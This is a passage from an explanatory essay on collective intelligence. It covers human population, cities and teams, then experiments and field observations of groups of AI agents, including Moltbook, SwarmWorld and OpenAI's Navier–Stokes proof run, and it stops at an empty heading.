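The population of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, had died out. The ranking fits the theory except that Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia. Henrich used the archaeologist Rhys Jones's estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, which gives 0.059 people per square kilometre, about twice the Australian figure. The regions also differed in other ways, since much of Australia is desert and the Americas had few large animals that people could domesticate. Five cases are too few to separate these effects from the effect of population.

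### What happens when a city doubles

Cities provide far more cases. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt and colleagues related a city's population N to its output Y with a power law:

Y = Y₀Nᵇ

Y₀ is a constant. If the exponent b is 1, output per person is the same in small and large cities. If it is above 1, people in larger cities produce more on average. The researchers found exponents of 1.27 for new patents in the United States, 1.12 for total wages there and 1.15 for economic output in China. The exponent for petrol stations was 0.77, because larger cities need fewer of them per person.

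Suppose a city of one million has an output of 100 and the exponent b is 1.15. A city of two million should then have an output of 100 × 2¹·¹⁵, or about 222, which is 11 per cent more per person. For patents, with an exponent of 1.27, the larger city would have 21 per cent more per person.

Muthukrishna and Henrich think such results are to be expected if innovation comes from combining ideas. However, the exponents depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. If the boundary leaves out commuter suburbs, it includes the commuters' output but not the commuters themselves, which makes output per person look too high. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues tried thousands of ways of drawing city boundaries in England and Wales. Most of the measures they examined rose in proportion to population. For the rest, the exponent varied considerably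 with the boundary.

Selection is another problem, since ambitious and well-educated people often move to large cities. Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues used Swedish population registers to adjust for this in *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (2019). They attributed only about half of the wage effect to interaction within cities and the rest to differences in who lived there. If the same split applied to the example above, doubling the population would raise output per person by about 5 per cent instead of 11. The exponents also come from comparing different cities, so a city that doubles in size may not follow them.

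### Larger teams, harder problems

Scientists increasingly work in teams. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. By 2000, a team paper was also 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

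Teams therefore seem to outperform individuals, but they also have more people. If team papers have at least 3.5 authors on average and 2.1 times the citations, they earn at most 0.6 times as many citations per author as solo papers. This figure is rough because nobody knows how much time each author spent. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and able scientists may attract collaborators more easily. A team may still be worth the extra people if the problem needs skills that no single scientist has.

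More researchers have not brought proportionally faster progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured an industry's research productivity by dividing its growth rate by its number of effective researchers, which they calculated as research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of roughly 35 per cent a year. Sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or almost 7 per cent a year. In Kremer's model, 18 times as many inventors would have made the growth rate 18 times as high.

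Total output can rise while output per researcher falls, provided the number of researchers grows fast enough. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and output per researcher falls by 3 per cent a year, after 40 years there are 4.8 times as many researchers, each producing 30 per cent as much as before. Total output is 42 per cent higher.

Research productivity may fall because the remaining problems are harder, or because researchers duplicate one another's work. With a parallelization exponent of 0.75, an 18-fold increase in researchers raises effective effort only 8.7-fold. Duplication would then explain about a quarter of the fall in chip research productivity on a logarithmic scale, and other causes would explain the remaining decline, which is roughly ninefold.

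The choice of measure matters even more. Doubling the transistor count of an early chip added 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a later chip added a billion. Measured by transistors added, each researcher has become thousands of times more productive. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth because economic growth is usually measured that way. Their results show that steady percentage growth has required more and more researchers, but they don't show that modern chip designers achieve less than their predecessors.

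### Challenger

Henrich and Muthukrishna argue in *What makes us smart* (2023) that political, legal and scientific institutions help groups reason by encouraging some ways of thinking and suppressing others. Institutions can also stop a group from using what its members know.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The company made the shuttle's booster rockets, which had rubber O-rings to seal their joints. The engineers feared that the rings would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could kill the crew. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53 °F (12 °C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

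NASA's booster managers challenged the advice not to launch. Thiokol's managers withdrew to discuss it, and four of them reversed the recommendation although engineers still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission found that the officials with final authority over the launch had not known about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

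The engineers had also failed to present their best evidence. During the call, they discussed earlier flights with damaged rings, including one in warm weather, so the link with temperature looked weak. Using records that NASA and Thiokol already had, the commission added the flights without damage and found a much clearer pattern. Rings had been damaged on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66 °F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63 °F or below.

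In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that both engineers and managers had gradually come to accept some damage as normal because earlier shuttles had returned safely with it, so, in her view, past success made the warning harder to recognise. She rejects the view that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. On either account, the organisation failed the best-member test that night, although none of those engineers could have built a shuttle alone.

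### Whether earlier leaps were social

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* claims that each earlier leap in intelligence was a new form of social organisation, "not an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware". Its examples are the large social groups of primates, human language, and institutions based on writing. It suggests that a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

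The primate example is doubtful. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicts brain size but sociality does not (*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, 2017). In human evolution, brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, which was certainly a change in individual hardware. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that brains and culture grew together, since larger brains could store more knowledge, which helped people get the food those brains needed. In their simulation, culture was more likely to start accumulating if individuals were already good at learning for themselves.

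Evidence from later prehistory doesn't settle why human culture began to develop faster. One theory is that the brain changed biologically. *The Acheulean handaxe* (2016) points out that signs of modern behaviour appeared in Africa, disappeared between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned, which a permanent improvement in the brain doesn't explain. Changes in population size could explain such reversals, but Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that African populations were shrinking when modern behaviour first appeared.

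The claim is strongest for writing, printing and modern science, because human brains can't have changed enough in 5,000 years to explain them. But these inventions also made individuals more capable. Someone who has learned algebra can solve problems alone that nobody could solve before people invented it.

The paper's inference that the next leap will also be social is weak. During recorded history, people could hardly improve their brains, so most progress had to come from what they learned and how they organised themselves. But AI developers can improve both the individual model and the way many copies work together.

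## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can run the equal-resource test directly with AI agents by giving a model the same tasks, tools and total compute whether it works alone or in a group.

### How a group divides and combines its work

A group of agents usually follows the same steps as a human project team. A person or an agent splits the job into parts and assigns them. The agents work on their parts, share what they find, check one another's results and merge them into one product. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a group that maintains software this way. Some agents look for faults and report them, and others write fixes. Review agents examine the fixes before a merge agent adds them to the product. Without a central check, one agent's mistake can spread as others build on it.

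Groups also need shared memory, because a single agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Agents can message one another, but each has more to read as the group grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative called stigmergy, in which agents communicate by changing their surroundings. For example, an ant that has found food leaves a scent trail that other ants follow. AI agents can similarly edit documents, program files or a list of unfinished tasks. In experiments at Anthropic, each agent had its own virtual computer, and the group shared a forum and a code repository.

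Designs differ mainly in who communicates with whom. In the simplest design, several agents attempt the same task separately and a program takes the most common answer. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Under central coordination, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the job, and the others report only to it. With free messaging, any agent can contact any other, and the agents decide among themselves who does what.

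### Ten agents or ten times the budget

Suppose a company has 100 programming problems, each with automatic tests that show whether a solution works. An agent that spends one hour on each problem always solves 30 of them, has a 50% chance of solving each of another 20, and never solves the other 50. On average it solves 40.

The company then has ten copies of the agent spend an hour each on every problem, without communicating, and keeps any solution that passes the tests. The chance that all ten fail on any given one of the 20 uncertain problems is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The group therefore solves 50 problems, enough to pass the best-member test.

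For the equal-resource test, the company gives one agent ten hours on each problem. This agent can run the tests itself and start again after each failure, so it should solve the 20 uncertain problems too. If the extra time also lets it finish 10 problems that were too long for an hour, it solves 60 and the group fails the comparison. But long runs can go wrong, for example if the agent keeps returning to an early mistake, and the group passes if the agent solves only 45.

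The group finishes each problem in an hour instead of ten, whichever side solves more. The group's result also depends heavily on the automatic tests. Without them, the company would have to pick one of the ten solutions at random, which would bring the average back to 40. None of the copies solves any of the 50 hardest problems, because they all attempt the whole problem in the same way. An orchestrator might help the group solve some of these if it can split them into parts.

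### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and group design, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: independent agents, debating agents, a centrally coordinated group, and a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct messages between workers. They aimed to give every arrangement the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

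The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a group did the same work.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
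| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Debating groups did almost as well as centrally coordinated ones on financial analysis, and slightly better than a single agent on web research and office tasks. Across all the groups and tasks, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another studies the companies' official filings and a third assesses the effect on their operations. Crafting in Minecraft can't be divided this way. To make a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks on a grid and crafts the wall. A centrally coordinated group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the agent that crafted the wall contributed anything, and the messages used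 up part of the budget.

On financial analysis, the groups passed Kim and colleagues' version of the equal-resource test. They presumably passed the best-member test too, since a member with only its share of the budget shouldn't do better than a single agent with the whole budget. The groups were more reliable, since their success rate was higher, but we can't tell from an average whether they solved any problem that a single agent never would. On crafting, every kind of group failed the equal-resource test.

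The independent groups did badly partly because a program joined the agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how well voting would work. But Kim and colleagues cite work by Smit and colleagues in which debate didn't reliably beat asking one model several times and taking the most common answer.

#### How far the results extend

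The token budgets may not have been equal. Single agents and centrally coordinated groups had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per token, which implies that the groups used about three times as many tokens. If so, the groups' failures are stronger evidence against using groups, and their success on financial analysis is weaker evidence in favor.

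Even the intended budget of 4,800 tokens, or roughly 3,600 words, was very small. In a group of three, each agent would have about 1,200 words for all its reasoning and messages. Kim and colleagues warn that agents have too little left for reasoning once a group exceeds three or four members. That may not apply to agents that work for hours, because messages could take up a much smaller share of their budget.

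Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve, but the evidence is mixed. The rule fitted 15 of 16 cases on software repair and computer administration. On financial analysis, however, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5 per cent alone and 79 per cent with central coordination. The effect was also no longer significant in the statistical model once the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

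The study reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of what the agents wrote, and don't mean that 17 times as many answers were wrong. Independent groups failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks, only 1.18 times the single-agent rate of 53.4 per cent. There is better evidence that checking prevents particular mistakes. In 16 to 25 per cent of cases, single agents overlooked something they had already established, compared with 8 per cent for centrally coordinated groups.

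Larger and more varied groups gave little further benefit. In a side experiment with up to nine agents, the older of two Google models did best in groups of seven, while debating groups of the newer one did best at a smaller size. Centrally coordinated mixtures of models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups of only the stronger model, while debating mixtures scored 2 points higher. These results give little support to Hong and Page's claim that diversity can beat ability, though Kim and colleagues tested mixtures only on web research.

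### Larger groups and newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and more recent ones can work in much larger groups. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests comparing 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Going from one agent to ten produced most of the improvement. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Ten agents therefore passed the best-member test, and adding 90 more mainly made the work faster.

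Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more favourable conclusion in September 2026. According to Understanding AI, their teams of agents scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only a team succeeded. The teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

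This is the best evidence so far that a group of AI agents can solve a wider range of problems as well as work faster. But "plenty" doesn't necessarily mean equal, and the claim about range is based on one task. A single agent might have failed that task because its record of the work grew too long, in which case a better memory could help as much as more agents.

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the parallelization exponent for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is between 0.5 and 0.7. With those values, ten agents work 3.2 to 5 times as fast as one (10⁰·⁵ is 3.2 and 10⁰·⁷ is 5.0) but use two to three times as much computing for the same result. On these figures, a group fails the equal-resource test whenever one agent could do the same work by running for longer, though the Microsoft and Berkeley result suggests that one agent sometimes can't.

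#### Groups that fall short

Groups may have the most to gain when each member holds information that the others lack, as in Hayek's account of markets. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports results from Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that divides the necessary information among the agents. In more than 1,600 runs, leading models exchanged many messages but failed to combine what they knew into a correct answer. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more never succeeded. No member could have solved these tasks alone, so even occasional success would have passed the best-member test.

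Weak members can also hold a group back. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) studied teams that improved their methods with experience. On the OfficeQA Pro benchmark, a strong agent scored 28.5 alone and a weak one scored 2.7. The best mixed team scored 21.5, below the strong agent alone, although the strong agent's solo score was measured before any such improvement. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made it harder for the strong agent to notice its partner's mistakes.

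Communication overhead appears even when a project seems easy to divide. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured computing use in groups that built web applications. The average use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes an informal test in which 50 recent OpenAI agents had three hours to build a colony. Four of them spent 11 minutes choosing who should fertilise a single block of wheat. The web study measured computing use rather than quality, and the Minecraft test had no single agent for comparison, so neither shows whether the group did better than one agent would have.

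### Training models to work together

Some of these difficulties may come from training rather than from group work itself. Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent systems at OpenAI, told interviewers that earlier models learned to reason alone. He said messages from other agents interrupted the models' reasoning, and the models seemed to work better by themselves. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching shared goals.

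The resulting models no longer need a fixed hierarchy and can organise themselves to suit the task, so studies of older models, including Kim and colleagues' study, may underestimate what current groups can do. But in describing the training, Brown did not compare the same model with and without it, and he attributed the improvement mainly to models becoming more general and powerful. He also gave group work less than a tenth of the credit for OpenAI's 10,000-agent mathematics run.

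To isolate the effect of training with other agents, researchers would need two versions of one model that differ only in that training. They could then test each version alone and in groups, on the same budget. If the training improved solo performance as much as group performance, it would have made the model more capable in general rather than better at working with others.

### Inheriting tools without talking

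In 2026 Pal, Wang and Buehler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a simulated world called SwarmWorld to study whether AI agents, like people, can inherit tools and techniques from others they have never met. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, its map has 72 by 54 squares and contains materials such as chitin, cellulose and minerals. The researchers placed 200 agents in it and asked them to build devices that would protect the environment against drought, pollution and storms. The agents all started out the same, with no assigned roles.

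The researchers compared four conditions:

| Condition | What the agents could do |
|---|---|
| Full culture | Talk, teach, trade, and copy or edit one another's devices |
| No communication | Examine and copy devices, but not talk, teach or trade |
| No explicit culture | See physical changes in the world, but not copy programs or learn who made them |
| Separate worlds | Work alone, with 100 agents in 100 worlds |

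Comparing full culture with no communication shows what talking adds. Comparing no communication with no explicit culture shows the value of inheriting other agents' programs. The separate-worlds condition shows how much agents gain simply from living in the same place.

Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) reports that most reuse of technology began with an agent observing an existing device rather than receiving a message about it. In one case, an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied the device's program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. Some agents came to specialise in exploring and others in building or maintenance.

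Finally, the researchers removed all the agents, exposed the devices to further disasters, and scored how well the whole set of devices kept working. The shared world without explicit culture averaged 0.0446, about 25 per cent higher than the best results from the 100 separate worlds, which came to 0.0356. Since its agents could neither talk nor copy programs, the advantage must have come from sharing a world or from having more builders in it.

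The result passes the best-member test, and the benchmark was demanding because it was the best of 100 attempts. Whether it passes the equal-resource test depends on how the researchers matched the two sides. Soha reports that the isolated agents had the same opportunity to make decisions. If each agent had the same number of decisions, 200 agents together scored only a quarter more than the best one alone, which would be a modest gain for so much extra work. If both sides had the same total number of decisions, the shared world was more reliable with the same resources.

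The advantage also depended on the goal. Envisioning notes that isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best device. Downes (2026) quotes the researchers as concluding that they had found "a bounded form of swarm advantage", which is greatest when a job requires building and maintaining many technologies that work together. Explicit culture increased collaboration, but its effect on the devices' usefulness depended on the measure and the length of time.

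### One model that reasons like a group

A single AI model can also write out its reasoning as if several people were talking. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) argues that this helps explain why models such as DeepSeek-R1 do well on hard problems. Before answering, these models write a long chain of thought that often includes questions, objections to earlier steps and passages that reconcile conflicting ideas.

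The researchers had another language model read each chain of thought to identify the perspectives in it. This model marked questions, disagreements and changes of viewpoint, estimated the number of speakers, and described each one's personality and expertise. The reasoning models showed more variety than models that hadn't learned to reason at length. However, a reader can find several voices in a text with one author, such as a novelist's argument between two characters.

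The study therefore also tried to show causation. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that accompanied expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy roughly doubled, from 27 to 55 per cent. In separate experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers began to use more conversational reasoning. Models that first practised on dialogues also improved faster than those that first practised on monologues.

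These experiments are good evidence that a conversational style can improve reasoning, but they don't show that the model contains several thinkers. An expression of surprise may prompt the model to recheck its last step, as a careful person working alone would. The supposed speakers share the same training and read the same text, so they have no private information and are likely to share many errors. Kim and colleagues similarly classify a model that reflects on its own work as a single agent, because all its reasoning happens in one sequence.

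*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* makes the stronger claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. Two of its three authors also worked on the original study, so it isn't independent confirmation. The best-member and equal-resource tests don't apply here, because one voice can't be separated from the model and tested alone. A closer test would be to train a model to reason in a single voice, checking its work as often as the conversational model does and using the same number of tokens. If it did equally well, the checking would explain the improvement, and "society" would describe only how the model writes.

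## Observations of large AI agent populations in use

Most controlled experiments use no more than a few hundred agents, but populations of thousands or even millions already operate outside the laboratory. In some, the agents share only a platform, and each does what its owner set it up to do. In others, they work on a common task, usually one a developer gave them.

### Probing Moltbook

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a discussion forum where AI agents, rather than people, post, comment and vote. The agents run on software called OpenClaw, which connects them to commercial language models.

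Cooperation is hard to tell from coincidence in ordinary conversations, so for their Superminds Test, Li and colleagues planted probing agents on the site. These agents looked like ordinary users but posted tasks with known answers, and the other agents were free to respond as they liked. The tasks came in three tiers of decreasing difficulty, so that results on the easier ones could help explain failure on the harder ones.

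To test joint reasoning, the probing agents posted questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. To test information synthesis, they posted school arithmetic problems and split the necessary facts among several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while separate comments gave her games per year and points per game. To test basic interaction, they posted a number and a counting rule, and another agent only had to write the next number.

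| Tier | Posts | Posts without a reply | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 98.4% | 4 posts had a comment with the right answer |
| Information synthesis | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments gave the right answer |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count |

Judged as a whole, the discussions reached the right answer on 0.14 per cent of the exam questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that commonly power the agents, scored 7.0 and 15.7 per cent alone. Moltbook therefore failed the best-member test by a wide margin, but nearly all of the gap came from questions that drew no comments. On the 35 questions that did draw comments, the discussions got three right, while the two models got five and seven. That difference means little, because GPT-5.2 got only three right when the researchers retested it on the same 35 questions for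 another comparison.

Most of the comments (76.5 per cent) were superficial or irrelevant. Li and colleagues also gave the discussions to nine models as background reading, after removing any explicit answers. Three models then did better on the questions, five did worse and one stayed the same.

On the arithmetic problems, 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were correct, so the agents could combine scattered facts when they tried, though they rarely did. Ordinary posts drew little more discussion, and even popular threads seldom went beyond one round of replies.

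The study has no human comparison. Someone who posted 2,158 exam questions on a human social network would probably get few answers too, and that wouldn't show that people can't solve problems together. The test shows that putting capable agents on one platform doesn't make them cooperate, but it doesn't measure what they could do together if they had a reason to.

### Whether the network's shape explains the silence

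A larger study of the same site, *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, August 2026), covers 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments from January to March. Only 174,458 of the 1.6 million registered agents appeared in these records. Of the posts, 93.5 per cent had no reply, so the rest averaged roughly 20 comments each.

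Lu and colleagues blame the shape of the network. In their account, a few very active agents, or hubs, attract most of the comments, and the commenters don't respond to one another. To measure this, they counted how many threads each agent had joined and gave every thread with at least three participants a score of

1 − G

where G measures how unequal those counts are among the participants. The score is 1 if everyone in the thread is equally active across the site, and it falls towards 0 as hubs dominate. Moltbook averaged 0.41, compared with 0.52 for Reddit, 0.58 for the programming site Stack Overflow and 0.69 for people talking face to face at a conference.

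This score doesn't measure who answered whom, so a thread of equally active agents who ignored one another would score 1. A long exchange between one very active agent and several newcomers would score badly.

The accompanying experiments support the explanation less than Lu and colleagues suggest. The researchers placed agents built on 22 language models in fixed arrangements, such as pairs, groups of five and groups around a hub. The score depended on the arrangement and hardly at all on the model, but this was inevitable because the researchers had decided which agents met. Under identical conditions, the share of agents that adopted a proposed convention ranged from almost none to almost all across models, so the model seems to matter as well as the connections between agents.

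They also simulated 100 much simpler agents. A convention that began with 5 per cent of them spread to about 91 per cent when they met in pairs. It died out when they met in threes, because an agent then adopted it only if both of the others already had. When 15 per cent held the convention at the start, it reached 97 per cent even in threes. Groups may therefore need a critical mass before a convention spreads. The simulation doesn't test the claim about hubs, because none of its arrangements had one.

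Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the spread of conventions, not problem-solving. They also had no second AI platform for comparison, so they can't separate the agents' effect from that of Moltbook's feed. If the feed shows most new posts to very few agents, that alone could explain much of the silence.

### Puppet accounts and human operators

The number of accounts on Moltbook is a poor guide to the number of independent agents. Lu and colleagues looked for puppet accounts, which a single operator coordinates, using four warning signs: very heavy posting, posts less than a second apart, near-identical text, and many accounts posting in one thread within seconds. About 66 per cent of active agents showed at least one sign, and 37 per cent at least two.

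A manual check of 200 flagged accounts confirmed that 94 per cent were puppets. But the most common sign was rapid posting, which is evidence only of the automation expected of an AI agent, so the 37 per cent figure is probably safer.

People also took part. Of 149,574 agents with profiles, 35 per cent had a verified account on X (formerly Twitter), which Lu and colleagues treat as a sign of a human operator. Verification may identify an agent's owner but not who wrote a particular post, because an owner might write the text, suggest a subject, or leave the agent alone for weeks.

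This weakens the evidence in both directions. A striking conversation on Moltbook may be the work of one person with several accounts, so it isn't good evidence of spontaneous cooperation. If a third or more of the accounts exist only to broadcast, their failure to answer an exam question is weak evidence of what cooperating agents could achieve. Even if they all replied, a thousand accounts running the same model with the same instructions could have a tiny effective number of independent agents.

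### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI gave its agents a common task. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof about the equations that describe moving fluids:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, such as stirring. The condition on the right means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for example by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. A solver may prove either that flows with no outside force always stay smooth (statement A or B) or that a flow can break down under some smooth force (statement C or D).

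OpenAI claimed that its agents had proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which a fluid flow breaks down even though the outside force on it is smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that breaks down and solve the equation for the force it would need, but that force normally becomes infinite too. The agents' solution is a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it speeds up. The terms describing its motion grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), the proof doesn't cover flows without an outside force, which are what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

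#### What people contributed

OpenAI's staff steered the work throughout. They began on 1 September with all the open Millennium problems, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them, and gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. Encouraged by this, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The group that succeeded, about 88 hours after the launch, had received such help.

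Other mathematicians contributed indirectly. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to make fluids break down under a rough force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were extending this method to smooth forces with the help of AI, and the rumour turned out to be about their work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw that work before its release, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The rumour itself was also useful because it suggested that the problems were within reach.

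OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, or about one every 20 minutes per agent if all 10,000 ran throughout. Moltbook's agents solved little, but a shortage of messages can't explain that, because they had produced twice as many posts and comments in three months. OpenAI's agents had a stronger model, a common goal and people who passed useful results between groups.

#### Whether outsiders have confirmed the proof

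Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to write a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. People still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the one Clay had posed, and that the argument in the 166-page paper was sound.

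The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". But TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved journal or similar outlet, survived at least two years of scrutiny and won broad acceptance, and that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. By 20 September, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), nobody outside OpenAI had announced a full independent check of the Lean files. Later that month, Gusev and Bernal Neira described the mathematical review as incomplete.

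In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the code and the paper contain different arguments. They illustrate the general problem with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it even though the original argument was wrong.

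OpenAI's paper has subtler mismatches with the code. One lemma controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest theorem in the code needs m + 5, so the code proves a weaker result than the paper claims. For another estimate, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem to be true, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but the written proof still depends on human review.

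#### How much the number of agents mattered

Nobody has run the comparison that would show how much the number of agents mattered. Noam Brown, who gave teamwork less than a tenth of the credit, told an interviewer he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. According to Understanding AI, 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs are expensive. In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". One outside estimate is that a customer would have paid about $22 million.

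A full equal-resource test would also take too long. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours use 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a single agent at the same speed about a century. A group of 1,000 could match the total in 37 days, and a group of 100 in a year. If either group succeeded, the extra agents probably added speed more than ability.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a Claude model coordinating about sixty other agents had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42 per cent of the zeros, and Claude raised the figure to more than 66 per cent. It wrote about 31 million tokens, compared with 130 billion in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, roughly 4,000 times as many. Claude's result shows that important results don't always require thousands of agents, but the problems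 were different, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's run was wasteful.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If it is correct, a 10,000-agent run may not have been the only way to get such a result. But the pair had spent about a year on related problems and could by then read OpenAI's proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that nobody outside their team had yet checked the new claim.

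### More results than people can check

Gusev and Bernal Neira tried a much cheaper kind of directed work at Purdue University. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research topic or a whole field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result, and the agents verified their work by proof or computation where possible.

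Within weeks, the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part of this output they had checked. They estimated that checking all of it would take months, and don't claim that all of it is correct or new.

The researchers conclude that agents can already do a large part of routine theoretical research in such fields. That may be true, but the unchecked part of the output can't yet support the conclusion, and the absence of errors in a sample depends on how the researchers chose it. The experiment is better evidence that checking is a bottleneck. The researchers also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46 per cent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output. Adding agents to such a project produces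 more candidate results, but reliable knowledge grows only as fast as people or trustworthy programs can check them.

### The Hugging Face incident

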